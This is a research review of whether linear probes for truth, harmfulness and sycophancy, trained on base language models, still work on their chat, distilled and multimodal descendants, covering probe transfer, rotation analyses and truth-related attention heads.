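Researchers have applied probes trained on a text-only base model to its text-only successors, such as chat models, which are made by training the base model further. These experiments involve no images, so they isolate the effect of new weights. The results can help predict how a parent model's probe might perform on its multimodal descendant's text, but not on its images.

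### Truth probes after chat training

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this test on truth itself. They computed difference-of-means directions in two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, from simple statements about six topics. Each probe learned from five topics and had to classify the sixth. They then applied the base models' probes to the chat versions, and to a Llama model that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They also used the directions for steering, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete change of verdict. The results for the chat version of Llama were:

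| Test topic | Accuracy, native probe | Accuracy, base model's probe | Steering, native vector | Steering, base model's vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

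Across all three successors, the base model's probe scored between 2.3 percentage points below the native probe and 4.7 points above it, and beat it in 12 of 18 comparisons. It can beat the native probe because neither was trained on the test topic. The base model's steering vectors were within 0.04 of the native ones and did at least as well in 17 of 18 comparisons.

This is the best evidence that a truth direction can still be used for reading and steering after further training. But the statements are short and mostly affirmative, so the direction that survived may track how closely the terms in a statement are associated rather than whether the statement is true. Du and colleagues also dropped a fourth successor, a fine-tuned Mistral, from the probe test because its results on these statements were no better than guessing.

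Negated statements are a harder case. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with their chat versions on sentences such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Native probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly in every model, before and after chat training. Several base models still answered badly when asked whether the statements were true. Chat training fixed their answers, mainly by changing how the models used information they already had.

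To find where the repair happened, Laubrock copied activations between versions of the same model, one group of tokens at a time. By the middle layers, the repair was in the tokens after the statement, which contain the instruction to reply with one word and the cue for the answer. In earlier layers, the statement's own tokens also contributed, strongly in one of the four models examined. A probe that reads the end of the statement is therefore likely to detect less of the training's effect than one that reads the last token before the answer.

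### Harmfulness probes after distillation

Tsatsos tested probes for harmful requests on successors that had changed more. The four base models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 series, and each had two successors, the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model made by the company DeepSeek. DeepSeek made the reasoning models by distillation (training a model on text written by a stronger one), using 800,000 samples curated with its R1 model.

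The training prompts came from XSTest, a collection of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that share alarming words. "How can I kill a Python process?" is one of the safe ones. Tsatsos averaged the activations of each prompt's last eight tokens at one layer, fitted a logistic regression, and always tested it on kinds of request that were missing from its training data. The old probe then ran on the successors with its weights, offset and scaling unchanged. The AUROCs on XSTest were:

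| Base model | On the base model | Distilled model, old probe | Distilled model, native probe | Chat model, old probe | Chat model, native probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

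The old probe's AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. With only 450 prompts, a somewhat larger loss is still possible, about 0.045 in the least certain case. On a second collection, OR-Bench, the changes were between −0.015 and +0.053.

The old probe often did better on the successor than on the model it came from, because the successors separate safe from unsafe requests more clearly. Native probes, which are trained on the successor itself, improved more. On the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B, the old probe's AUROC rose by 0.027 but was still 0.025 below the native probe's. An old probe's AUROC can therefore rise even when the probe works less well than a native one.

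Distillation rotated the direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one by 30 to 35 degrees, and chat training rotated it by 17 to 34 degrees. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUROC. Tsatsos also measured class separation, the distance between the two classes' average scores in units of their spread. Under the simple rotation model from earlier, the old probe's separation would be the native probe's multiplied by the cosine of the angle, which is 0.82 to 0.86 for the distilled models. The measured ratio was 0.88 to 0.98.

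Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights, where the probe can't detect it. As an invented example, suppose the two classes' averages differ by (3, 0) in the base model and by (3, 2) in the successor. The direction has turned by 34 degrees, but a probe that uses only the first entry still measures a gap of 3. If both entries have a standard deviation of 1, a native probe can also use the second entry and reach a separation of 3.61, so the old probe keeps 83% of the separation, which equals the cosine of the angle. If the second entry has a standard deviation of 4, it's too noisy to help much, so the native probe reaches only 3.04 and the old one keeps 99%.

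The share the old probe keeps can therefore exceed the cosine when the direction turns towards something a native probe can't use either. This explanation is plausible, but Tsatsos treats the pattern, which rests on four distilled models, as exploratory. Among the chat models, the share kept was above the cosine in two cases and below it in the other two.

To test whether a 30-degree turn meant damage to the safety concept, Tsatsos measured how far 38 control directions had turned. These came from the same prompts, with labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five of the labels were arbitrary ways of dividing the eight groups of prompts in half. The other three marked prompts of above-median length, prompts that open with "How", and prompts with a capital letter on any word after the first. In three families, distillation turned the safety direction slightly more than all 35 arbitrary ones, and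 in the fourth slightly less. The direction for length turned more than the safety direction in every family. Distillation therefore seems to have turned most directions by a similar amount. A study of truth directions in multimodal models would need the same controls before it could attribute a rotation to anything specific to truth.

Laubrock used the same measure of separation for a different property, whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Probes moved between base and chat versions lost at most 0.15 in separation when applied to the text's own tokens. For a probe with a separation of 3, a loss of 0.15 would lower AUROC by about 0.005. Probes at the last token, where the model forms its answer, transferred only partly. Laubrock rescaled each model's activations with that model's own averages and spreads, which makes the test slightly easier than Tsatsos's.

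### Text-only baselines and new prompts

A probe that only detects certain words would survive almost any training, because the successor model receives the same words. Survival is therefore interesting only if the probe detects something more. Tsatsos compared the probes with classifiers given only the text of the prompts. The best classifier, based on short sequences of characters, had an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below the probes' 0.878 to 0.931.

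On OR-Bench, whose benign requests sound harmful for other reasons, the text classifier scored 0.640. The base models' probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840, so the weakest probe beat the text classifier by only 0.03. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign requests, which shows that they responded partly to the appearance of harm.

Changing the prompts affected AUROC more than changing the model. The base probes' AUROC was 0.09 to 0.24 lower on OR-Bench than on XSTest, whereas moving a probe to a successor model never changed its AUROC by more than 0.053. Laubrock found an even clearer case within single Gemma 3 models, where probes trained to recognise AI-written newspaper articles tended to score short chat messages by humans as more AI-like than those by AI. Classifiers based on word frequencies did at least as well as the probes on this task, so the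 probes may have detected little beyond style.

Thresholds were less stable than rankings. Tsatsos's old probes wrongly flagged 38% to 68% of the benign OR-Bench requests on the distilled models, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models, although their AUROC hardly changed.

Word counts are a weaker alternative explanation for the accuracy of truth probes, because the true and false statements about cities use the same names. A better baseline would be a direction for association or for word probability, like the one Marks and Tegmark derived from likely and unlikely text. If both that direction and the truth direction survive, the test needs statements that distinguish between them.

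### Moving a probe to an unrelated model

The activation spaces of models from different developers don't share axes, so a probe trained on one model needs a map before it can be used on another. Alpman and Altun fitted Procrustes rotations for all 30 ordered pairs of six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. They used 600 neutral, unlabelled sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset.

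On TruthfulQA, difference-of-means probes moved between the first four models had an AUROC of 0.82 and kept 86% of the native probes' margin over chance. They kept only 74% of the margin of native logistic regression, a stronger classifier on this task. On harmful requests and the difficulty of mathematics problems, the moved probes were within about 0.01 of the native ones. They also detected more than words, scoring 0.95 on one collection of harmful and harmless requests, compared with 0.76 for two classifiers that saw only the text.

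These results come from 60% of the way through each model, and the choice of layer had a large effect. At the halfway point, the moved TruthfulQA probes scored only 0.67, while the native ones still scored 0.81.

Alpman and Altun tested several maps more flexible than the rotation. These maps fit the sentences better but transferred probes less accurately. With the rotation, the two models' activations for held-out neutral sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.60. Ridge regression, a linear map with a penalty on large weights, raised this to 0.71. But over all 30 pairs, the TruthfulQA probes scored 0.81 with the rotation and 0.74 with ridge regression. Neural networks also fit better than the rotation and transferred probes worse, and the rotation still transferred them better even with 20,000 sentences.

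The reason is that each map loses some information when fitted to the sentences. In a simple case, ridge regression multiplies a direction with variance s by s/(s + λ), where λ is the size of the penalty. With λ = 1, a direction with a variance of 100 keeps 99% of its length, and one with a variance of 0.1 keeps 9%. Shrinking the second direction adds almost no error on neutral sentences, since they hardly vary along it, but it ruins any probe that depends on that direction.

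Real probes depend on directions in which the neutral sentences vary little. The quarter of directions with the most variation contained 97% of the total, but about 20% of the native TruthfulQA probe lay outside that quarter. Ridge regression shrank the quarter with the least variation about seven times as much as the quarter with the most. Rotation preserved the probes better because it can't shrink anything within the space that the sentences cover. With 20,000 sentences, probes moved by rotation had an average cosine of 0.43 with the native difference-of-means direction, compared with 0.07 to 0.14 for probes moved by ridge regression or the nonlinear maps.

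Logistic regression and similar methods improve a probe's accuracy by correcting for how the activations vary, which gives extra weight to directions with little variation. Those directions are noisy and match poorly between models. One probe that corrected fully for this variation scored 0.85 on its own model's TruthfulQA answers but only 0.60 when moved to another model. The plain difference of means scored 0.87 and 0.82 respectively. Tuning a probe for maximum accuracy on the original model may therefore make it less accurate when reused on another.

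Fitting the map on unlabelled prompts from TruthfulQA itself raised the moved probes' AUROC to about 0.86, although Alpman and Altun suspect that shared templates helped. They also found that a native probe matched a moved one with only about 21 labelled TruthfulQA examples, so transfer saves little labelling.

The developers of Qwen3.5-9B, one of the six models, describe its series as natively multimodal. Probes from other model families typically scored 0.85 on it, close to the 0.875 for probes trained on Qwen3.5-9B itself, so multimodal training evidently doesn't prevent this kind of transfer. But every input was text, and Qwen3.5-9B was not trained from any of the other five models.

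### Labels that depend on the model's behaviour

Probes for behaviour that varies between models, such as giving in to a user, transfer less well than probes for properties that don't depend on the model, such as whether a request is harmful. Alpman and Altun trained probes to predict whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user. Difference-of-means probes fell from 0.78 on the model they were trained on to 0.71 on another, and logistic regression probes fell from 0.82 to 0.62.

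Part of this loss arose because the models often gave in on different prompts. Even a probe that perfectly predicted the first model's behaviour would have been wrong about the second on those prompts. Over all prompts, these differences in behaviour accounted for 31% of the difference-of-means probes' loss, and the change of direction accounted for the rest. On a narrower set, in which the user argued against an answer the models shared, differences in behaviour accounted for 98%. The tests covered only 32 claims and four models, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

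Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) faced the same ambiguity in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*. They asked three base models, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-2B and Yi-6B, for numbers that chat models often decline to give, such as the percentage of women in an occupation. They also recorded each model's activations at the end of a harmless sentence made up of "This document describes" and the occupation's name. They trained a linear regression to predict the base model's answer from those activations, then applied it unchanged to the corresponding chat model and compared its predictions with the chat model's answers.

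The native probes show roughly how well a probe could do. In the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, their predictions for most attributes of occupations correlated at about 0.7 with the model's answers, and some correlations exceeded 0.9. In the two smaller models, many correlations were around 0.6. The base models' probes did about as well as the native ones on many attributes, especially those of countries, but considerably worse on others, particularly for politicians and invented names. In many of the cases where the base models' probes did poorly, the native probes did too.

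These answers have no agreed correct values, so the study concerns what models would say, not what is true. A probe could also fail to transfer because the chat model gives different answers from its base model. Successful transfers are easier to interpret, since they require both the direction and the answers to have stayed roughly the same. The reported correlations are all somewhat optimistic because they come from whichever layer worked best.

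Behavioural directions can carry over poorly from a base model to its chat version, as refusal shows. When Du and colleagues added the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B's own refusal vector to its activations, it refused all 100 harmless requests. The base model's refusal vector made it refuse only 8%. The truth vectors worked in the same chat model, so the failure is specific to refusal. Developers use chat training to teach models to refuse, but they have little reason to use it to change facts such as which country Paris is in. The result fits the earlier finding that chat training changes how sycophantic lies relate to other falsehoods.

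### Traces of the fine-tuning itself

Training can also make true and false answers easier to separate for reasons unrelated to truth. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) took five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters and fine-tuned one copy of each on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and another on plausible but wrong answers. Before fine-tuning, the best probes distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84. Afterwards, probes separated the two copies' activations almost perfectly.

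Because the two classes now came from different copies, a probe could succeed just by telling the copies apart. To check, Zolfaghari trained two more copies on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty. Probes distinguished these copies with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards, so fine-tuning alone evidently leaves a trace that a probe can detect.

The trace and the supposed honesty direction were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine below 0.05 in every model, so the trace probably isn't the whole explanation. But removing the trace made the honesty probes less confident. Rewording the questions hurt the probes much more, lowering AUROC to between 0.52 and 0.59. A steering test was inconclusive because vectors large enough to affect the answers often made them repetitive and nonsensical. The honesty direction therefore seems tied to the training questions, and the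 rise in separability is poor evidence of a stronger representation of truth.

These were native probes, so the study doesn't show whether an old truth probe would have survived. It does show a mistake to avoid when comparing a parent with its multimodal descendant. If most of the true examples come from one model and most of the false ones from the other, a new probe can score well just by telling the models apart. A frozen probe can't learn this shortcut because it predates the training, although the trace left by that training might still shift its scores. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* tests its frozen truth probes on a topic left out of their training, then scores them on the fine-tuned models under a plain prompt and three system prompts to catch any drift caused by the prompt.

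### Predictions for multimodal training

If multimodal training resembles these cases, a truth probe trained on the parent model should keep nearly all of its AUROC on simple factual sentences in the multimodal descendant. An AUROC loss of a few hundredths and a 30-degree rotation of the truth direction would both be normal. The probe's threshold is more likely to need adjusting than its direction. A difference-of-means probe at the end of the statement should be safer than a finely tuned classifier at the last token before the answer. Probes for refusal or for giving in to the user are more likely to fail than truth probes.

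How widely the prediction applies depends on how much training changed the model, which anyone with both models can measure without labels. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos compared each prompt's activations before and after training and found average cosines of 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. Models trained only by reinforcement learning stayed at 0.9998 or higher. The old probes worked on those too, but the models had barely changed, so this did not test whether probes survive substantial changes. If a multimodal descendant's activations for plain text have a cosine of 0.5 with its parent's, the results from the distilled models are only weak evidence that the old probe will still work.

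There is also good reason not to assume that the harmfulness results apply to truth. A classifier can partly tell from a request's words whether it is harmful, but judging "Paris is in Japan" requires knowledge that isn't in the sentence. The results of Du and colleagues partly address this concern, but only for short statements of well-known facts.

The bigger gap is that none of these tests used images. The successors received the same kind of text as their base models, and the labels kept their meaning. Adding images can change both the input and what the labels mean. In Tsatsos's experiments, switching to a new collection of text prompts reduced a probe's accuracy several times more than switching to a new model did. A probe trained on a base model could therefore pass every text test on its successor and still fail on images.

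## Truth-related attention heads before and after multimodal training

In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Choi and colleagues made the most direct comparison so far of truth-related information in text-only parent models and their multimodal descendants. They trained a probe on every attention head in both parent and descendant. Heads that scored well in the parent usually scored well in the descendant too. The researchers then used the parent's scores to adjust how strongly each head influences the descendant, with mixed results.

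### Attention heads and Truth Scores

An attention head copies information between tokens. When processing a token, it gives that token and each earlier one a weight aₛ, and these weights sum to 1. Its output is Σₛ aₛVxₛ, where xₛ is the activation vector of token s and V is a matrix that determines what the head copies. To help answer whether a tree stands in front of a train, a useful head might put most of its weight on the visual tokens that show the tree.

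Vicuna-7B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 in total, and each head outputs a vector of 128 entries. Each layer joins its heads' outputs into one vector of 4,096 entries, multiplies it by a matrix that mixes information from the different heads, and adds the result to the residual stream.

A head's Truth Score is the accuracy of a probe that uses only that head's output to tell answers that fit the context from hallucinated ones. For example, one question in the HaluEval dataset is which national park contains a mountain visible from Hesk Fell, a hill in northern England. The accompanying passage supports the answer "Lake District", while the hallucinated answer is "Yorkshire Dales". Choi and colleagues recorded each head's output x at the answer's last token and trained a probe σ(θ·x), where σ converts θ·x into a probability. They trained on four fifths of the examples,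 tested on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every example. The Truth Score is the average test accuracy, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

For multimodal models, the context can be a picture instead of a passage. Truth Scores therefore measure grounding, not truth about the world.

Strictly, a Truth Score describes a block of entries in a layer's output rather than a single head. Choi and colleagues recorded the activations after the matrix that mixes the heads, then cut the resulting vector into blocks of 128 entries, so each block contains contributions from all the heads in its layer. The parent and descendant can still be compared because their entries correspond. A high correlation between their scores is slightly more informative than it would be for individual heads, since a rotation of the whole residual stream would have spread each block's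 information over the others.

### Correlations within and between families

Choi and colleagues compared Vicuna-7B with LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT. They also compared Qwen2.5-7B with two multimodal descendants, Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct and an "omni" model that also handles sound. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the developers of Qwen2.5-VL trained the language model along with the rest of the system, so frozen weights alone can't explain any inheritance in that model.

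For each pair, they calculated the correlation between the two models' Truth Scores across all heads. They did this with three matched sets of data:

- Both models read the same HaluEval text.
- Both read that text, and the descendant also received a black image.
- The parent read passages from PhD, a collection of questions about pictures, while the descendant saw the pictures.

The correlations ranged from about 0.77 to 0.98. The PhD test is the most demanding of the three because its passages contradict the pictures. A passage might describe a tree that the picture doesn't show, so the correct answer to whether there is a tree would be "yes" for the parent and "no" for the descendant.

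Choi and colleagues also used different datasets for parent and descendant. For instance, they gave the parent text from HaluEval and the descendant images from RLHF-V, which pairs model-written answers with human corrections. Correlations between Vicuna and its LLaVA descendants fell to between 0.51 and 0.64. It's unclear how much of this drop comes from multimodal training, because Choi and colleagues don't report how well one model's scores on HaluEval match its scores on RLHF-V.

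Mistral-7B, which is unrelated to Vicuna, had a correlation with it of only 0.04 to 0.08. The paper concludes that the arrangement of truthful heads is specific to a lineage. But when models are trained from different random weights, nothing makes similar heads end up in the same positions. Head 5 of layer 12 in Mistral doesn't correspond to head 5 of layer 12 in Vicuna. The two models could therefore have very similar heads in a different order and still show a near-zero correlation.

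### Layer depth and other explanations

The Mistral comparison is a better test of whether the correlations only reflect depth. Early layers have processed little of the input, so their heads might score poorly in every model while later heads score well. Two models' scores would then correlate even if multimodal training had preserved nothing specific to individual heads.

If a depth pattern common to all such models accounts for a share s of the variation in each model's scores, and the rest is unrelated, then the correlation between two unrelated models is s. Mistral has the same number of layers and heads as Vicuna, and their correlation was at most 0.08. The common pattern would therefore explain at most about 8% of the variation, which is far too little to produce the correlations of 0.51 to 0.64 within the Vicuna family.

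A depth pattern specific to the Vicuna family could still explain much of the correlation. Multimodal training might preserve which layers contain the information but change which heads within each layer contain it. Subtracting each layer's average score before calculating the correlation would test this, but Choi and colleagues report only the overall correlations.

The wording of the answers is another possible cause. In the HaluEval examples that Choi and colleagues print, the right answer is a name and the hallucinated one is a full sentence. If that difference is common in the dataset, a head could score well by detecting length, and the same heads would probably detect length in the descendant. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) recommends comparing a probe with a floor, which is the accuracy of a classifier given only the wording. For one of Marks and Tegmark's tests on negated statements about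 Spanish words, this floor was 0.50, while the probes reached 0.96 and 0.99 in two LLaMA-2 models. Truth Scores have no such floor. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the PhD answers are all "yes" or "no". The PhD questions may contain other clues, though.

Truth Scores are measured using context, which also limits what they can show about factual statements presented alone. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the angle between the truth directions for statements with and without context. In four language models, the two directions were roughly perpendicular in early layers and converged in the middle ones. A head that reliably detects agreement with a passage may therefore reveal little about the direction a probe uses for a bare statement such as "Paris is in France", especially in early layers.

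### Weight drift

Choi and colleagues explain the inheritance by showing that multimodal training barely changed the attention weights. They measured the difference between two models' weight matrices with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between entries. The average over layers and heads was about 0.03 between Vicuna and its LLaVA descendants, compared with about 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral.

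The small difference in weights within the family is informative, but the large difference from Mistral is less so, because reordering the heads of a single model would also produce a large difference in weights without changing its behavior.

Another proposed explanation is that truth-related heads survive because they are in layers that changed little. The weights changed most in early layers, and 16 of LLaVA-1.5's 20 highest-scoring heads are in layers 10 to 31. But those are 22 of the model's 32 layers and contain 69% of its heads, so 20 heads picked at random would include at least 16 from those layers about one time in five. A stronger test would check whether the heads whose weights changed least also had the most stable scores.

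Small changes in weights can also add up to large changes in activations. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) compares LLaVA-1.5-7B's representations of images and captions before and after instruction tuning, using a score that is lower when the two match better. The score fell from 0.47 to 0.33 for middle layers but barely changed for late layers, from 0.13 to 0.14. Some of the improvement may come from the connector, which LLaVA's developers also trained at that stage. Even so, the middle layers' image representations changed considerably although the model's attention weights had changed little.

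### The same heads but not necessarily the same directions

Choi and colleagues trained new probes in every model, so their correlations show that the same heads contain the information, but not that it still lies along the same direction. If training had applied a different random rotation to each head's 128-entry vector, the correlation would still be 1, but the parent's probes would fail.

A retrained probe can also reverse its direction without changing the Truth Score. In the PhD data, the answer that is right for the parent is wrong for the descendant, so a clue in the wording of the question and answer would indicate "right" for one model and "wrong" for the other. A probe retrained on each model would learn the appropriate sign and score equally well on both. A frozen probe would score below 0.5 on the descendant, which would reveal that it had relied on the wording.

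Such small changes to the weights are unlikely to have randomly rotated each head. So although the weight measurements are indirect, they are better evidence than the Truth Scores that the directions survived.

Choi and colleagues transferred probe weights only between unrelated models. They fitted a Procrustes rotation from Vicuna's probe weights to Mistral's, then used the rotated probes to compute Truth Scores on Mistral. These scores had a correlation of 0.31 with Mistral's native scores, compared with 0.10 without the rotation. They take this as a sign that unrelated models partly share context-truthfulness but represent it along different axes. However, they fitted the rotation to Mistral probes that had already been trained on labelled examples, which gave it an advantage.

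A probe trained on Vicuna could be applied to LLaVA without rotation. Choi and colleagues had the parent model's θ for each head and the descendant's activations, but they don't report how accurate the parent's θ was on the descendant, or the angle between the two models' θs.

### Strengthening the truthful heads

Choi and colleagues also tested whether Truth Scores are useful for reducing hallucinations. Their method, TruthProbe, multiplies the output oₕ of each head by a gate gₕ before the layer adds it to the residual stream:

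gₕ = 1 + λ · norm(Sₕ).

Here Sₕ is the head's Truth Score, λ sets the gating strength, and norm rescales the scores within each layer. Suppose a layer has three heads with scores of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50. Centred rescaling subtracts the layer's average, which gives 0.10, 0 and −0.10. With λ = 7.5, the gates are 1.75, 1 and 0.25, so the best head becomes stronger and the worst much weaker. Min-max rescaling maps the highest score to 1 and the lowest to 0, which gives 1, 0.5 and 0. With λ = 0.2, the gates are 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0.

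The gate uses only one number per head to scale the head's entire output, and it never uses θ. So even if a parent's scores worked perfectly in a descendant, that would not show that the parent's truth direction had survived. By contrast, *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), an earlier method, selects heads whose probes are accurate and shifts their activations along the probes' truth directions.

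For the multimodal models, Choi and colleagues used two tests of hallucination. CHAIR-I is the percentage of objects mentioned in a model's picture descriptions that aren't in the picture, so lower is better. POPE asks whether a particular object is present. The POPE results here are for photographs from the COCO collection:

| Model | CHAIR-I, no gate | CHAIR-I, parent's scores | CHAIR-I, own scores | POPE accuracy, no gate | POPE accuracy, parent's scores | POPE accuracy, own scores |
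|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 6.99 | 5.36 | 6.20 | 86.9 | 86.7 | 86.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 6.91 | 4.94 | 6.56 | 87.7 | 88.3 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct | 6.14 | 5.56 | 5.26 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-Omni | 5.26 | 5.94 | 5.54 | 85.1 | 87.3 | 87.1 |

With the parent's scores, CHAIR-I improved in three models and got worse in the omni model. One of the largest gains was in LLaVA-1.5, where the share of descriptions with any hallucinated object fell from 23.0% to 17.4%, or 28 fewer out of 500. But CHAIR doesn't penalise a model for leaving out real objects, so vaguer descriptions would also improve the result.

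For LLaVA-1.5, the POPE results look more like a greater willingness to answer "yes" than better grounding. On COCO, the gate raised recognition of objects that were present from 79.1% to 80.1%, but false "yes" answers also rose, from about 5.3% to 6.7%. On a second collection, A-OKVQA, false "yes" answers rose from about 15% to 19%. These false "yes" rates can be calculated from the accuracy and recognition rates because half of the questions concern absent objects.

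A similar shift explains much of the improvement on text. Using scores from its parent model, LLaMA-2-7B, raised Vicuna's accuracy at recognising hallucinated answers in HaluEval from 38.9% to 48.5%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. The reported precision and recall imply that the share of items on which Vicuna gave one of the two verdicts rose from about 21% to 70%.

Later tests on more models gave mostly small gains. On GQA, a benchmark of questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct improved from 57.7% to 58.0% and InternVL3-9B from 60.5% to 62.4%. The omni model rose from 11.4% to 46.9%, but its starting score was so low that the gate may have corrected the format of its answers rather than improved its image recognition.

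Using the parent's scores in a descendant also requires tuning. Choi and colleagues chose λ and the type of rescaling for each model by testing settings on validation data. On CHAIR, the best λ for LLaVA-1.5 was 7.5 with Vicuna's scores and 4.5 with its own. These different λ values complicate the comparison between inherited and native scores, which also came from different datasets. Reusing the parent's scores still saves computation, since probing LLaVA-1.5 took 5.6 times as much as probing Vicuna, and probing LLaVA-NeXT took 21.8 times as much.

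Random gates between 0 and 2, tried as a check that the Truth Scores mattered, lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on COCO from 86.9% to 86.1%. But the gates based on Truth Scores stayed between 1 and 1.3 on POPE, so the random gates disrupted the model much more. Shuffling the Truth Scores among the heads of each layer would have been a fairer control.

Choi and colleagues also mapped which parts of a picture the heads attended to. In LLaVA-1.5, the three highest-scoring heads attended to the people or objects mentioned in the question, while the attention of the three lowest-scoring heads formed stripes that barely changed with the question. The low-scoring heads were mostly in the earliest layers, so depth may explain part of this contrast.

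A high Truth Score doesn't by itself show that a head affects the answer. Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, give an example from three models that handle sound and images. They asked each question once with a recording and once with a picture, and found two directions that helped predict whether the model's answers would differ. Moving the activations along these directions had almost no effect on the answers, much like moving them in random directions, whereas moving them along the directions that encoded the chosen answer had a large effect.

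### Better answers after visual training

A model's answers are even more indirect evidence about its truth directions. Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sight Beyond Text*, trained six text models on images and then tested only the language model, without pictures. They followed LLaVA's two-stage recipe, with 80,000 instruction examples in the second stage. They fine-tuned every model in full and four of them with LoRA as well. One of their tests was TruthfulQA in a multiple-choice form:

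| Parent model | Before | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 34.1% | 35.8% | Not tested |
| Vicuna-7B | 47.0% | 35.8% | Not tested |
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 34.6% | 32.9% | 35.6% |
| OpenAlpaca-3B | 34.2% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 38.9% | 40.2% | 46.0% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | 44.6% | 41.0% | 44.6% |

Multimodal training made only some of the models more truthful, although the paper's subtitle says that it enhances truthfulness. LoRA never lowered the score, but full fine-tuning lowered it in three of six models. Vicuna is a fine-tuned LLaMA, and the two had the same score after full visual training, so visual training seems to have removed the advantage Vicuna had gained on this test from chat training.

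Tu and colleagues obtained most of the gains by training the models on the text of the instruction data without the images. Adding the images improved results by an average of 2.5 percentage points across three models and three measures of truthfulness and ethics.

Tu and colleagues didn't probe the models' activations, so their results don't show what happened to a truth direction. LLaMA-2 could have improved by using an unchanged direction more effectively, much like the chat models in Laubrock's work on negated statements. Vicuna may have scored lower without losing its truth direction. Its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, fell from 78.1% to 52.5%, which suggests that full fine-tuning had damaged its ability to answer questions more generally.

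Measuring activations and behaviour together helps, but only if the measurement accounts for direction. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) compared the distance between a model's average activations for opposite behaviours, such as sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies, before and after fine-tuning. Changes in this distance correlated with changes in behaviour for all seven concepts examined. But the distance can stay the same when the direction changes, so it can't show whether a probe trained before fine-tuning would still work.

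### Unchanged truth probes on text

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have taken a truth probe from a text-only model's residual stream and applied it unchanged to that model's multimodal descendant, even on plain text. The closest tests are by Du and colleagues and by Alpman and Altun. Du and colleagues studied chat models, which had no training on images. Alpman and Altun's transfers to a multimodal model used a fitted rotation and came from models that weren't its parent.

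Attention weights change little within the Vicuna family, which supports the earlier prediction that such a probe would usually work on short factual sentences. The prediction is least certain for fully fine-tuned models that lost much of their ability on text, such as Tu and colleagues' version of Vicuna.

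## Whether truth probes can judge claims about images

Suppose a model receives a picture of a blue banana followed by the sentence "The banana is yellow." A probe that has learned world knowledge should score the sentence as true, because bananas are normally yellow. A probe that has learned grounding should score it as false, because the banana in the picture is blue. A probe trained on the model's text-only parent could give either score, as with the misprinted map that puts Paris in Japan.

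| Sentence | Picture | World-knowledge probe | Grounding probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The banana is yellow | Yellow banana | True | True |
| The banana is blue | Yellow banana | False | False |
| The banana is yellow | Blue banana | True | False |
| The banana is blue | Blue banana | False | True |

Ordinary photographs are a weak test of whether a probe tracks the picture or world knowledge, because the two differ only when the picture is unusual. Suppose a share p of the test pictures conflict with world knowledge, and half the sentences about each kind of picture are correct. A perfect world-knowledge probe that ignores the pictures has an AUROC of 1 − p for grounding, counting ties as half. It scores 0.90 when 10% of the pictures are unusual, which looks like success, but 0 when all of them are.

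*Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) introduced a suitable set of pictures, Visual CounterFact, which recolours objects with well-known colours, such as strawberries. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) used 469 of these pictures and asked either what colour "this strawberry here" is or what colour a strawberry "usually" is. A probe test needs the same care with wording, because "The banana is yellow" could be about one banana or bananas in general. If the model is shown the blue banana, a probe that tracked truth in the full sense would score "This banana is yellow" as false and "Bananas are usually yellow" as true.

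As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether a truth probe trained on text can judge claims about images. The available evidence comes from probes trained on multimodal models, studies of conflicting inputs, and one text-trained probe tested on speech.

### Honesty directions from prompts about images

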